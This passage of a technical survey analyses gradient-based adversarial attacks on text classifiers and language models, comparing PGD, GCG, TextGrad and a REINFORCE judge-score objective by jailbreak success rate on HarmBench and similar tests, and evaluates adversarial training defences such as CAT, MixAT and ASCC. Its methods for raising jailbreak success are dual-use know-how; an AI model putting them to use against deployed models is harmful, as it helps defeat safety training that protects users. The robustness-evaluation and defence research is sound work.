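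The theorem also defines a critical point as one where the gradient is zero, which cannot be right on the simplex. For example, a linear loss with slopes of 1 and 2 for two tokens has the same non-zero gradient everywhere, yet the update converges to the first token. A critical point should instead be defined as one from which no allowed direction lowers the loss to first order.

Even with this correction, the theorem applies only to the relaxed loss. It does not bound the loss of the rounded suffix, and a critical point may not be a good solution.

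### Comparison with a reimplemented PGD

Biswas and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models, using 50 requests from each of four datasets. An attack counted as successful only if one automatic judge classified the reply as the unwanted behaviour and a second gave it a score above a threshold. The table gives success rates in per cent at the lower of two thresholds. The last column is for SoftPromptThreats, which optimises embeddings freely and, in this test, rounds them to the nearest tokens at the end.

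| Model | Exponentiated gradient | GCG | Reimplemented PGD | Embeddings rounded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Vicuna | 31.5 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 60.0 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Falcon | 50.5 | 47.5 | 25.0 | 19.5 |
| MPT | 45.5 | 43.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 |

Exponentiated gradient descent had the highest success rate on all five models at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, GCG did better on MPT, with 42.0% against 39.0%. All attacks ran for the same number of iterations, which gave GCG far more computation than the others, so its lower success rates elsewhere favour exponentiated gradient descent. Rounding embeddings once at the end was the least successful method throughout.

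The comparison with PGD is harder to interpret because the step sizes differ. Biswas and colleagues used 0.01, whereas the 2025 experiments of Geisler and colleagues, which follow the original settings, used 0.11. Adam typically moves each entry by about the step size, so the difference between two tokens can grow by roughly 0.02 per iteration at the smaller step size and 0.22 at the larger. A row becomes one-hot once one token leads all the others by 1, which takes about 50 iterations at the smaller step size and five at the larger if the gradients keep pointing the same way. PGD's poor results may therefore come from the settings as much as from the method.

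Biswas and colleagues also report that the median loss approached zero within 200 iterations on every model, although only 20.5% of the attacks on Llama 2 succeeded. The relaxation gap may explain this discrepancy, since they do not specify whether the plotted loss is for the relaxed or the rounded suffix. The model may also have produced the target opening and then continued harmlessly.

### Replacing the fixed target

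Geisler and colleagues (2025) address this second problem. Their objective is the average score that a judge model gives to the attacked model's own replies. They estimate its gradient with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. The attack collects up to four replies and weights each one by its score minus the average score of the others. It then makes replies with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

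For example, three replies with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 0.75, −0.45 and −0.3. In practice, the attack also adjusts the weights slightly so it still gets a signal when all the scores are equal. The attack can then optimize toward any reply that scores well, even if it looks nothing like the original target.

The next table shows success rates in per cent for 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for such attacks.

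| Model | GCG, fixed target | PGD, fixed target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 56 | 88 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 54 | 87 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 17 | 56 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 57 | 73 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 87 | 95 | 94 |

With the fixed target, PGD was well ahead on Llama 3 and clearly behind on Llama 2 and the larger Gemma model, while the two methods were practically equal on the other two models. With the new objective, GCG had the higher rate on all five models, though by only one point on Vicuna. PGD had more freedom in these tests, since it could optimise 25 tokens before the request and 25 after it, while GCG could optimise only a 20-token suffix. PGD also ran for 5,000 iterations, compared with 500 for GCG.

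The objective often mattered more than the optimiser. For GCG on Llama 3, changing the objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73%. A low success rate with a fixed target can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

The new objective also weakens PGD's advantage in speed, which depends on each of its many small steps requiring little computation. In one experiment, the objective multiplied the computation per step by 33.3 for PGD and by 9.4 for GCG. Both attacks generate new replies at every step, but GCG uses them to evaluate hundreds of candidates, while PGD uses them for a single update.

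The benchmark *Claudini* (2026) ranks 33 existing attacks by their average loss on random target sequences, giving each the same amount of computation. PGD came ninth, just behind GCG. ADC, which also relaxes the tokens, came tenth, and GBDA came 24th.

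## Why a few steps can suffice, and when they do not

TextGrad overtakes most search-based attacks within about five iterations, while PGD attacks on language models run for thousands. Convergence theory guarantees very little after five steps, so it does not explain the difference.

### The general convergence bound

On a constrained set, PGD can finish at a corner where the gradient is not zero. Researchers therefore measure its progress with the gradient mapping,

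G(x) = (x − Π(x − η∇f(x)))/η,

which is the movement in one projected step divided by the step size. Without constraints it equals the gradient. On a convex set it is zero exactly when no allowed direction lowers f to first order.

Suppose the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the step size is 1/L. Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang (2013), in *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization*, show that each step then lowers f by at least ‖G‖²/(2L). All the steps together cannot lower f by more than f₀ − f*, the difference between its starting value and its lowest value. After T steps, therefore,

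smallest ‖G‖² so far ≤ 2L(f₀ − f*)/T.

If the starting loss is 3, the lowest loss is 0 and L = 1, the bound on ‖G‖² after five steps is 1.2, so ‖G‖ may still be about 1.1. For a single position, that excludes almost nothing, because with a step size of 1, ‖G‖ cannot exceed the largest distance between two points of a simplex, √2 ≈ 1.41. Lowering the bound on ‖G‖ to 0.1 takes 600 steps.

Lan, Li and Xu (2024), in *Projected gradient methods for nonconvex and stochastic smooth optimization*, note that the older rate is tight for gradient descent without constraints. For bounded convex sets they prove a different bound:

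2L²‖x₀ − x*‖²/(T(T − 1)) + 2LlD²/(T − 1).

Here x* is a minimiser, D is at most the diameter of the set, and l limits how strongly the function can curve downward. For any convex function, including any linear one, l is 0. If one position starts with 50 equally probable candidates, ‖x₀ − x*‖² is at most 0.98 and D² is at most 2. With L = 1 and T = 5, the bound is about 1.1 for l = 1 and 0.1 for l = 0. A small set and a nearly linear loss therefore help in theory too, although the bound is 20 times as large for 20 such positions together.

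TextGrad does not meet the conditions of either theorem. Its step size is not 1/L, its margin loss has a kink at zero, and its gradient is biased. Ghadimi and colleagues also cover noisy gradients, but they assume the noise averages to zero.

The attacker's goal is misclassification, not a small gradient mapping G. PGD can get stuck at a point where G is zero but the input is still classified correctly, and it can cause a misclassification while G is large.

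TextGrad's speed must therefore come from the problem it solves. Hou and colleagues report the speed but do not analyse it. Their paper contains two of the five premises that could explain it: a loss that stops at the decision boundary and the sampling of real texts. The other three premises, and the step counts and probabilities below, are calculated from the paper's settings and have not been tested directly in experiments.

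### Crossing a boundary is easier than reaching a minimum

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as a wrong label has the highest score, even if the classifier is not confident in that label. TextGrad's margin loss is zero at the decision boundary and beyond it.

Most failures of Durgule's normally trained clothing classifier occurred at the first update, but the average loss kept rising over the following steps. A short attack would therefore have found most of the model's failures long before the loss converged.

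An attack's step length limits how soon it can reach the boundary. A theorem in Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, implies a minimum number of steps for PGD on images. Let m be the correct label's lead in logits, and suppose the lead can shrink by at most M per unit of distance. The attack then has to move at least m/M, which takes at least m/(Mα) steps of length α. With m = 3 and M = 5, the minimum distance is 0.6. One step of 0.8 might be enough, but an attack with steps of 0.05 needs at least 12. It will need more steps if they point in poor directions.

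This premise also requires a loss that leads to the boundary, and cross-entropy, the usual choice, sometimes does not. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SDM* with ten classes and two altered versions of the same image. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30.25% and the most probable wrong label 20.24%, so the attack fails, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. In the second, the correct label has 34.74% and a wrong label 57.45%, so the attack succeeds, although the cross-entropy is only 1.057. An attack that only maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first version, which fails.

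With two classes, as in film-review sentiment, cross-entropy cannot rank a failed attack above a successful one, because the prediction flips whenever the correct label falls below 50%. With ten classes, the correct label can remain the prediction with a probability just above 10% and a cross-entropy of almost 2.3. TextGrad's margin loss compares the correct label with the highest-scoring other label, so it always ranks a success above a failure. But Liu and colleagues caution that directly maximising such a difference, which they compute from probabilities rather than logits, tends to end in local optima. Their attack first lowers the correct label's probability and only then raises another label's.

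### The steps are long compared with the set

The centre of a simplex with 50 candidates is about 0.99 from each corner. The projection never lengthens a step, so reaching a corner from the centre with steps of 0.8 takes at least two iterations. Similarly, in PGD on images with a step of ε/4, a pixel moves from its original value to the edge of the box in four steps.

TextGrad's steps may be shorter than that for each position, depending on how it scales the gradient. Hou and colleagues describe scaling the site gradient and the substitution gradient to length 1, but do not mention scaling each position separately. On a literal reading, all positions share one substitution step of length 0.8. If 20 positions share it equally, each moves by 0.8/√20 ≈ 0.18 and takes at least six iterations to reach the nearest corner. A position that accounts for most of the gradient reaches a corner in fewer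 iterations.

Long steps cannot fully explain why a few steps can suffice. With the settings of Geisler and colleagues, PGD on a language model can also go from a row with equal weight on every token to a single token in about five steps, yet they run it for thousands. The scaling gives even a weak gradient a full step, so noise can move the variables as far as a useful gradient would.

### A nearly linear loss leads to a corner

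A linear function on the simplex is lowest at a corner, namely at the candidate with the smallest derivative. Suppose PGD starts with equal probabilities and the gradient stays constant. Let Δ be the difference between the derivatives of the two best candidates. PGD then reaches the corner in exactly

⌈1/(ηΔ)⌉ steps,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The projection subtracts the same threshold from every candidate that keeps positive probability, so the best candidate's lead over the runner-up grows by ηΔ per step. The runner-up has at least as much probability as the candidates behind it, so it is among the last to drop out. Once the best candidate's lead before the projection reaches 1, it gets all the probability, by the corner condition derived earlier.

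With η = 0.8 and Δ = 0.5, the lead grows by 0.4 per step. If there are only two candidates, the leader's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, so PGD needs three steps. With Δ = 0.02, it needs 63 steps. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula, so a longer list matters only because its two best candidates are likely to be closer together.

In TextGrad, Δ is the difference after scaling, which can be small. Suppose the 1,000 substitution derivatives of a 20-token text behave like independent random numbers from one normal distribution. When TextGrad scales them together to length 1, the derivatives of the two best of 50 candidates at a position differ by about 0.012 on average, and a gap of that size takes about 100 steps to settle. After five steps, the leading candidate at a typical position has a probability of only about 0.2. If TextGrad scaled each position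 separately, the average gap would be 0.056, which would take about 23 steps to settle, and the leading candidate would have a probability of almost 0.5 after five steps. A few words may stand out much more clearly in real gradients than in random numbers. Even so, most of TextGrad's variables have probably not settled by the fifth iteration.

The formula also assumes that the gradient is constant, which is true only of a linear loss. HotFlip's results suggest that the loss on text is far from linear. With a budget of 5%, an attack can usually change only one word of a film-review sentence. If the loss were linear, HotFlip's estimate would find the best single replacement. In Hou and colleagues' experiments with BERT, HotFlip succeeded on 9.26% of texts at that budget. The greedy search, which uses the same candidates but tests them on the model, succeeded on 18.04%, and TextGrad on 31.56%.

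The gap is even wider for RoBERTa and ALBERT. Against RoBERTa, at the standard budget of 25%, HotFlip succeeded on 23.30% of the sentences and the greedy search on 91.12%. Against ALBERT, at the same budget, the rates were 18.35% and 88.47%.

One linear estimate is evidently not enough to choose a replacement reliably, but the comparison does not isolate that weakness because the attacks also choose positions differently. Hou and colleagues criticise HotFlip for neglecting the choice of position, so some of its failures may come from changing the wrong word rather than choosing a poor replacement.

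TextGrad can work with a weaker form of linearity. The estimates need not be accurate for a whole swap, as long as the same candidates score highest on average over many texts for a few iterations. If the highest-scoring candidates change at every step, the gains from different steps cancel out and the probabilities stay spread out.

### The candidate list has already narrowed the search

With 50 candidates per position and five changes, a 20-token text has about 5 × 10¹² variants, as calculated earlier, and singling out one would take about 42 yes-or-no decisions. If all 20 tokens could be chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000, there would be 32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰ texts, and singling out one would take about 299 decisions. The masked language model and the filters narrow the search from the larger set to the smaller one before the first PGD step, so the iteration count does not include that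 narrowing.

The list helps greedy search just as much, so it can explain why attacks on classifiers are fast in general, but not why PGD would need less work than a search over the same candidates.

The difficulty of an attack also depends less on the size of the search space than on the share of texts in it that succeed. If one text in a thousand succeeds, 1,000 random draws have a 63% chance of finding at least one, however large the space is. Shortening the list of candidate replacements can even make an attack harder if it removes the ones that work.

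Searching a full vocabulary does not by itself require thousands of steps. GBDA searches BERT's whole vocabulary to attack the same classifiers, and with 100 iterations it succeeded on 93.37% of the texts in MNLI-m, a dataset of sentence pairs, where TextGrad reached 94.08%. This evidence is only partial, because GBDA has no hard limit on the number of changes, which makes its task easier.

### Sampling can succeed before the variables settle

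TextGrad's 20 final draws can contain a successful attack long before its probabilities converge. Suppose an attack has to change two particular words, each site variable is 0.5, and only the leading candidate works at each position, where it is sampled with probability 0.2. A draw then succeeds with probability (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.01, and 20 draws contain at least one success 18% of the time. If several candidates work at each position, with a combined probability of 0.5, a draw succeeds 6% of the time and 20 draws contain a success 72% of the time. Sampling therefore helps most when many different texts fool the classifier.

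Restarts add draws. Ten runs produce 200 final texts. If the draws are independent and each has even a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 87%.

It is therefore unclear how much the gradient contributes. Hou and colleagues' ablation removes the sampling and keeps the gradient, so it does not measure this contribution. One could measure it by drawing the same number of texts from the starting probabilities without taking any PGD steps. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise in a different attack, the attack still achieved about half its usual success rate.

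TextGrad might also be able to stop earlier than it does. It computes the loss of 20 real texts in every iteration, and a margin loss of zero for any of them means that text is a successful attack. But Hou and colleagues describe choosing the adversarial text only from the final draws, so an earlier success does not end the run.

### When more steps are necessary

Near-tied candidates slow PGD down, as the step-count formula shows. This may not harm an attack that samples tokens, because if "decent" and "fine" work equally well, drawing either is enough. It is worse for an attack that evaluates the model on mixtures of tokens, because an even mixture of two tokens can have a low loss even when neither token does on its own.

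Gradients that keep changing direction are a more serious obstacle. Zou and colleagues relate the distance PGD moves from its starting point to the angles between its steps. Five steps of length 0.3 end 1.5 from the start if they all point the same way, but only 0.67 if they are mutually perpendicular. If each step reverses the one before, the fifth ends 0.3 from the start.

Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, can also increase the number of steps an attack needs. Durgule trained a clothing classifier on PGD examples with ε = 0.1. Under attack, the classifier mislabeled some images early and others only after many steps, so a five-step test would have counted some vulnerable images as safe. A random start makes this more likely because, with a step of ε/4, a pixel that starts at one edge of the box needs eight steps to reach the other.

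Attacks that require an exact output lack most of TextGrad's advantages. To make a language model that always picks its most probable token produce a fixed 20-token reply, a single suffix must cross 20 boundaries, making the right token the most probable one each time. If each target token had an independent 0.9 probability of ranking first, the whole reply would appear only 12% of the time. These attacks also usually lack a short candidate list, and the PGD attack of Geisler and colleagues tests one rounded suffix per iteration instead of drawing many. The longer runs on language models therefore reflect a harder target and a larger search as well as a different optimiser.

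### A failed attack does not prove robustness

If PGD finds no adversarial example, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak. Zou and colleagues' results include a clear case of a weak attack. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses a label, half the time at random, and receives a reward if the guess is correct. On small photographs in ten classes, such a classifier labeled 88.50% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.74% for one with ordinary supervised training.

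After a 250-step PGD attack that allowed changes up to a Euclidean length of 7, the reinforcement-trained classifier kept 55.77% accuracy and the supervised one 5.00%. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the supervised model, but on the reinforcement-trained model the similarity fell to low and even negative values, around −0.2. There, PGD kept changing direction and made little progress.

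Adversarial examples for the reinforcement-trained classifier did exist. When Zou and colleagues tested it on the images that PGD had produced against the supervised classifier, its accuracy fell to 8.29%. Those images obeyed the same limit of 7, so its accuracy under the best possible attack within that limit is at most 8.29%, not 55.77%.

Their results with another norm lead to the same conclusion. In one test, PGD could change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 16/255, so the total change had a Euclidean length of at most 16/255 × √3,072 ≈ 3.48. After 100 steps, this attack had reduced the reinforcement-trained classifier's accuracy to 4.18%. Euclidean PGD with a limit of 3.5 could have reached any of the same images, but accuracy was still 65.52% after 250 steps. The extra steps did not make up for an update rule that worked badly on this model.

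Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but does not remove them. The classifier's advantage also nearly disappeared under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The classifier kept 11.96% accuracy, and the supervised model kept 11.6%.

Unstable gradients are not proof of false robustness, however. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at the start of the attack. The similarity averaged 0.76 for the model trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for one trained with ε = 0.2. Yet in a test at ε = 0.2 with 20 steps and three restarts, the second model kept 68.24% accuracy and the first kept 8.35%.

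Loss curves can mislead too. Durgule points out that the two models had similar average loss curves despite this gap of almost 60 points. But the curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The comparison shows that a curve at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one, not that similar curves can accompany a large difference in robustness at the same budget.

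The same problem occurs with text. Hou and colleagues attacked a BERT film-review classifier trained with ASCC, the convex-hull method. GBDA succeeded on only 27.71% of the texts, down from 85.70% for the normally trained classifier, but TextGrad succeeded on 92.00% and BBA, which uses no gradients, on 91.69%. Someone who used GBDA alone would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked very well.

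### Deciding when to stop

A tester can reduce the risk of false robustness by continuing to attack the texts that survive the first run. Each of the following changes addresses a different cause of failure:

1. **More steps.** Double the number of iterations and count the additional texts that fail. This helps if the attack was still making progress.
2. **More restarts.** New starting points help if the result depends on chance or on a poor local optimum. Ten failed runs are weaker evidence than they may seem. If each independent run had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time.
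3. **Other step sizes.** Shorter steps help if the attack overshoots, and longer ones if it cannot cross the set in time. Changing the update rule or the loss is worthwhile too, as the results of Zou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues show.
4. **A search-based attack.** This tests real texts without relying on gradients. If it breaks many texts that PGD did not, PGD's failures say little about the model.

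The tester should count a text as broken if any attack succeeds within the budget, and stop when further rounds break almost no new texts. If a round breaks none of 100 randomly chosen unbroken texts, its success rate on unbroken texts is probably below 3%. This limit applies only to that round's attack, and a different attack may do better.

Comparing results across budgets is another check. Every text allowed with a budget of two changes is also allowed with a budget of five, so an input broken at two must also count as broken at five. If an attack succeeds on fewer inputs at the larger budget, the optimisation has missed adversarial texts that exist.

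Even a careful series of attacks gives only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack. Showing that no adversarial text exists takes a mathematical proof or an exhaustive search, and the search is feasible when the attacker may change one word but not when the attacker may change five.

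## Few-step attacks inside adversarial training

Adversarial training updates a model on adversarial examples that target its current weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the perturbation of an input x with label y, and Δ is the constraint set. The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs it produces.

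Each update changes the weights, so the trainer has to run the attack again for every example in every batch. With K gradient steps in the attack, each example requires K + 1 gradient passes instead of one, so training takes about six times as much computation with five steps and 21 times as much with twenty. TextGrad requires even more, since five of its iterations take 100 gradient passes per training example.

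*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* lists several earlier ways to reduce this computation. Some methods reuse the gradient from the weight update to build the perturbation, and others backpropagate only through the first layer. Training with a single FGSM step from a random start can also match PGD-based training if the other training settings are right.

### Embedding perturbations or real words

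Hou and colleagues compared both kinds of training on a BERT classifier for SST-2. PGD-AT perturbed the token embeddings in five steps of size 0.03. FreeLB perturbed them in two steps of 0.1 on SST-2 and three of 0.03 on RTE. Hou and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's length for both methods, so only the number and size of the steps kept it small. ASCC took five steps inside the convex hull of each word's allowed substitutes.

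TextFooler-AT and TextGrad-AT train on real word substitutions instead. TextGrad-AT used five iterations and one restart. The variant TextGrad-TRADES combines the attack with TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy against robustness. The table shows accuracy in per cent. AdvGLUE is a benchmark of ready-made adversarial texts.

| Training | Unaltered texts | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE-R | AdvGLUE |
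|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.14 | 6.04 | 15.98 | 12.63 | 12.47 | 30.55 |
| PGD-AT | 92.31 | 10.15 | 23.72 | 12.52 | 15.49 | 36.80 |
| FreeLB | 93.52 | 7.30 | 26.19 | 14.66 | 18.84 | 27.77 |
| ASCC | 87.94 | 7.02 | 14.55 | 14.66 | 14.55 | 40.27 |
| TextFooler-AT | 88.16 | 16.03 | 49.70 | 20.81 | 19.82 | 54.86 |
| TextGrad-AT | 80.40 | 50.58 | 33.94 | 27.62 | 41.13 | 53.47 |
| TextGrad-TRADES | 81.49 | 55.91 | 35.53 | 32.02 | 39.43 | 51.38 |

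Training on embedding perturbations barely helped against TextGrad. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by ten points without lowering accuracy on unaltered texts, but TextGrad-AT did much better under all four attacks.

The short inner attack was enough to produce this gain, even though TextGrad ran for up to 40 times as many iterations in the test (20 iterations with up to ten restarts) as in training. Robust accuracy levelled off within two passes over the training data. Hou and colleagues did not train with a longer inner attack, so it is unknown whether more steps would have helped.

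### How robust is TextGrad-AT?

The 50.58% overstates the model's robustness, because BERT-ATTACK, which uses no gradients, brings the same model down to 27.62%. TextGrad was the stronger attack against the standard classifier, and such a reversal is a typical sign of false robustness. BERT-ATTACK also draws on a somewhat different list of candidates, so it may have found texts that TextGrad's filters exclude.

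Under the attack most effective against each model, TextGrad-AT keeps 27.62% and TextFooler-AT keeps 16.03%. This reduces TextGrad-AT's lead from 35 points to 12.

The results also depend on where an attack gets its replacement words. TextGrad-AT does better than TextFooler-AT under BERT-ATTACK and BAE-R, which, like TextGrad, take candidate words from a masked language model. TextFooler-AT does better under TextFooler and slightly better on AdvGLUE, whose creators used TextFooler as one of their attacks. The two models have not been compared under a word-level attack that differs equally from the attacks used to train them.

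Accuracy under attack means little unless accuracy on unaltered texts is also reported. SST-2 has about as many positive sentences as negative ones, so a classifier that always answers "positive" would be about 50% accurate under any attack. That is higher than the 41.34% that TextGrad-AT averages over the five robustness tests.

TextGrad-AT's accuracy on unaltered texts fell by almost 13 points, and its error rate nearly tripled. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of incoming texts come from TextGrad, the two models are equally accurate when

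93.14(1 − p) + 6.04p = 80.40(1 − p) + 50.58p,

which gives p ≈ 0.22. If the attacks come from BERT-ATTACK, p is 0.46.

Wrong training labels may explain part of the loss. Adversarial training gives each altered text the label of the original, but annotators rejected that label in more than half of their judgements on TextGrad's texts. A classifier trained on such texts learns to ignore words that change the sentiment. People agreed with the original label far more often for TextFooler's texts in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and TextFooler-AT lost only five points. Filtering the training texts through human or automatic label checks would test this explanation.

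### Continuous adversarial training of language models

Search-based attacks on language models, such as GCG, are too slow for the inner loop of adversarial training. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests. The attack makes a harmful reply more probable, and the weight update makes that reply less probable and a refusal more probable. Ordinary conversations in the same batch help the model stay useful.

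Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ran the inner attack for ten steps. Each step updates the perturbation of every token separately:

δᵢ ← Π(δᵢ + η gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖),

where gᵢ is the gradient at that token, η is 0.01, and Π shortens any perturbation longer than 0.05. If the gradient keeps its direction, the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball in five steps. Only eight of the 64 examples in a batch are adversarial, so a batch takes 8 × 11 + 56 = 144 gradient passes instead of 64. Ten inner steps make training only about 2.25 times as expensive.

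CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of 36 combinations of six models and six attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna and from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama 2. The models also became less useful. Fu and Wang measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model. This share fell for all six models, from 77% to 37% for Vicuna and from 91% to 16% for Mistral.

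### The in-context learning analysis

It isn't obvious why training on points between tokens should help against prompts made of tokens. Fu and Wang study the question in a much simpler model, a linear transformer that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains N solved examples and one unsolved one, and an embedding matrix W transforms the inputs first. Training perturbs the embedded examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker shifts the last M examples by up to ρ before the embedding. For the trained model, the expected error under attack is at most

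O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches different directions. For a given W, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound.

In the simple case of one-dimensional inputs with variance 1, W = 1 and very many examples, the trained model's prediction is the correct answer multiplied by 1/(1 + ε²). At ε = 1 the prediction is half the correct answer, and at ε = 3 it is a tenth. The model becomes robust by responding less to all inputs, including those an attacker hasn't altered.

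The bound is also loose. Its constant term comes from the average squared answer, which is 1 in this example. A model that always answers 0 has an expected error of 0.5, because the error is defined with a factor of ½. The bound therefore never shows that the trained model is better than one that ignores the prompt.

The attacker in this theory makes continuous shifts, too. The theorem shows that robustness can carry over from one continuous space to another, but it does not cover token swaps, which are discrete.

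Based on the bound, Fu and Wang modified CAT by adding a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values, and called the result ER-CAT. On Vicuna, the preference rate rose from 37% to 65%, but the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, also rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%. These comparisons do not isolate the penalty's effect, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect.

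### Adding paraphrases

*MIXAT* (2025) combines discrete and continuous attacks. It first paraphrases half of the harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies, then runs a ten-step PGD attack within a ball of radius 0.075 around the embeddings of each request. For the paraphrased half, the ball surrounds text that is already adversarial.

The table shows results for Zephyr 7B, an open language model, on 40 harmful requests. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one attack in the test succeeds. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. DualAT trains on paraphrases and embedding perturbations separately. All figures are percentages.

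| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on embedding perturbations protected the model mainly against GCG's suffixes, and training on paraphrases protected it mainly against rewritten requests, so it needed both. On Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, the "any attack" rate was 82.5% to 92.5% with CAT and 7.5% to 25% with MixAT.

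Forty requests is a small sample, and the results for CAT are noisy. Three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model gave "any attack" rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while MixAT's ranged from 12.5% to 17.5%. On 240 requests, with GCG left out of the attacks, the rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

MixAT took four hours on two processors and CAT took six hours and 40 minutes, but MixAT made only 300 weight updates to CAT's 760, so each MixAT update took about 50% longer. The shorter schedule does not explain MixAT's lead, since a shortened CAT run still had an "any attack" rate of 75%.

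Discrete search still slows training a lot, even when used sparingly. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the examples, with 100 iterations each instead of the usual 500, raised the training time on one processor from about two hours to 16.

*MIXAT* also tested whether attacks need to be regenerated as the model's weights change. Generating all adversarial examples in advance on the original model raised the "any attack" rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. Reusing old examples would save most of the inner loop's computation but lose much of the protection.

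### Predicting gradients instead of computing them

Skipping the backward pass also reduces the computation needed for the inner attack. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* fits a linear regression that predicts the gradient at the input from the activations of an intermediate layer, so an attack step needs only part of a forward pass. The table compares computed and predicted gradients in embedding attacks on Qwen3 4B. The one-step attack is FGSM, and the others use PGD.

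| Steps | ASR, computed (%) | ASR, predicted (%) | Successes per second, computed | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 6.5 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 32.4 | 6.5 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 35.6 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Predicting gradients instead of computing them makes each attack about 12 times as fast, whatever the number of steps. But its advantage in successes per second falls from 6.3 times at one step to 1.4 times at ten, because extra steps help only when the gradients are computed. The paper suggests that prediction errors compound from step to step. These errors affect GCG less because it checks every candidate with the true loss. With predicted gradients, GCG's success rate stayed about the same, and it produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second where it succeeded at all.

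The paper does not test the method inside adversarial training, where it has two disadvantages. Training needs a strong perturbation for each example, so successes per second are the wrong measure. The regression also fits one set of weights, and training keeps changing them. For a 3-billion-parameter model, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and it took 1,280 to 2,113 one-step attacks to save that much time. Fu and Wang's training run contains 60 × 8 × 10 = 4,800 attack steps. The time saved over that run would offset roughly two or three fits, while the weights change 60 times.

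### From embeddings to words

Every text is a sequence of embeddings, so a model that withstood every embedding sequence would withstand every text. Easley and Farquhar use an unrestricted embedding attack to estimate an upper limit on what token attacks can achieve. This reasoning does not extend to attacks restricted to a small ball around each embedding. If the ball contains no other token's embedding, robustness inside it does not guarantee that the model withstands even a single word swap.

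A convex hull contains the allowed substitutes, and Dong and colleagues found that training on it protects well against them. They used ten inner steps, while Hou and colleagues ran ASCC with five. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews.

| Training | Unaltered texts | Genetic algorithm | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Embedding ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
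| Real words chosen by HotFlip's estimate | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

Training on ASCC's mixtures even outperformed training on real words, so real words are not always the better training material. The quality of the inner attack also matters, and HotFlip relies on a single linear estimate. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic algorithm attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

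Much of ASCC's protection was in its embeddings. When Dong and colleagues froze these embeddings and trained a new recurrent network on them normally, the network kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic algorithm attack, compared with 7.9% for a network with standard embeddings.

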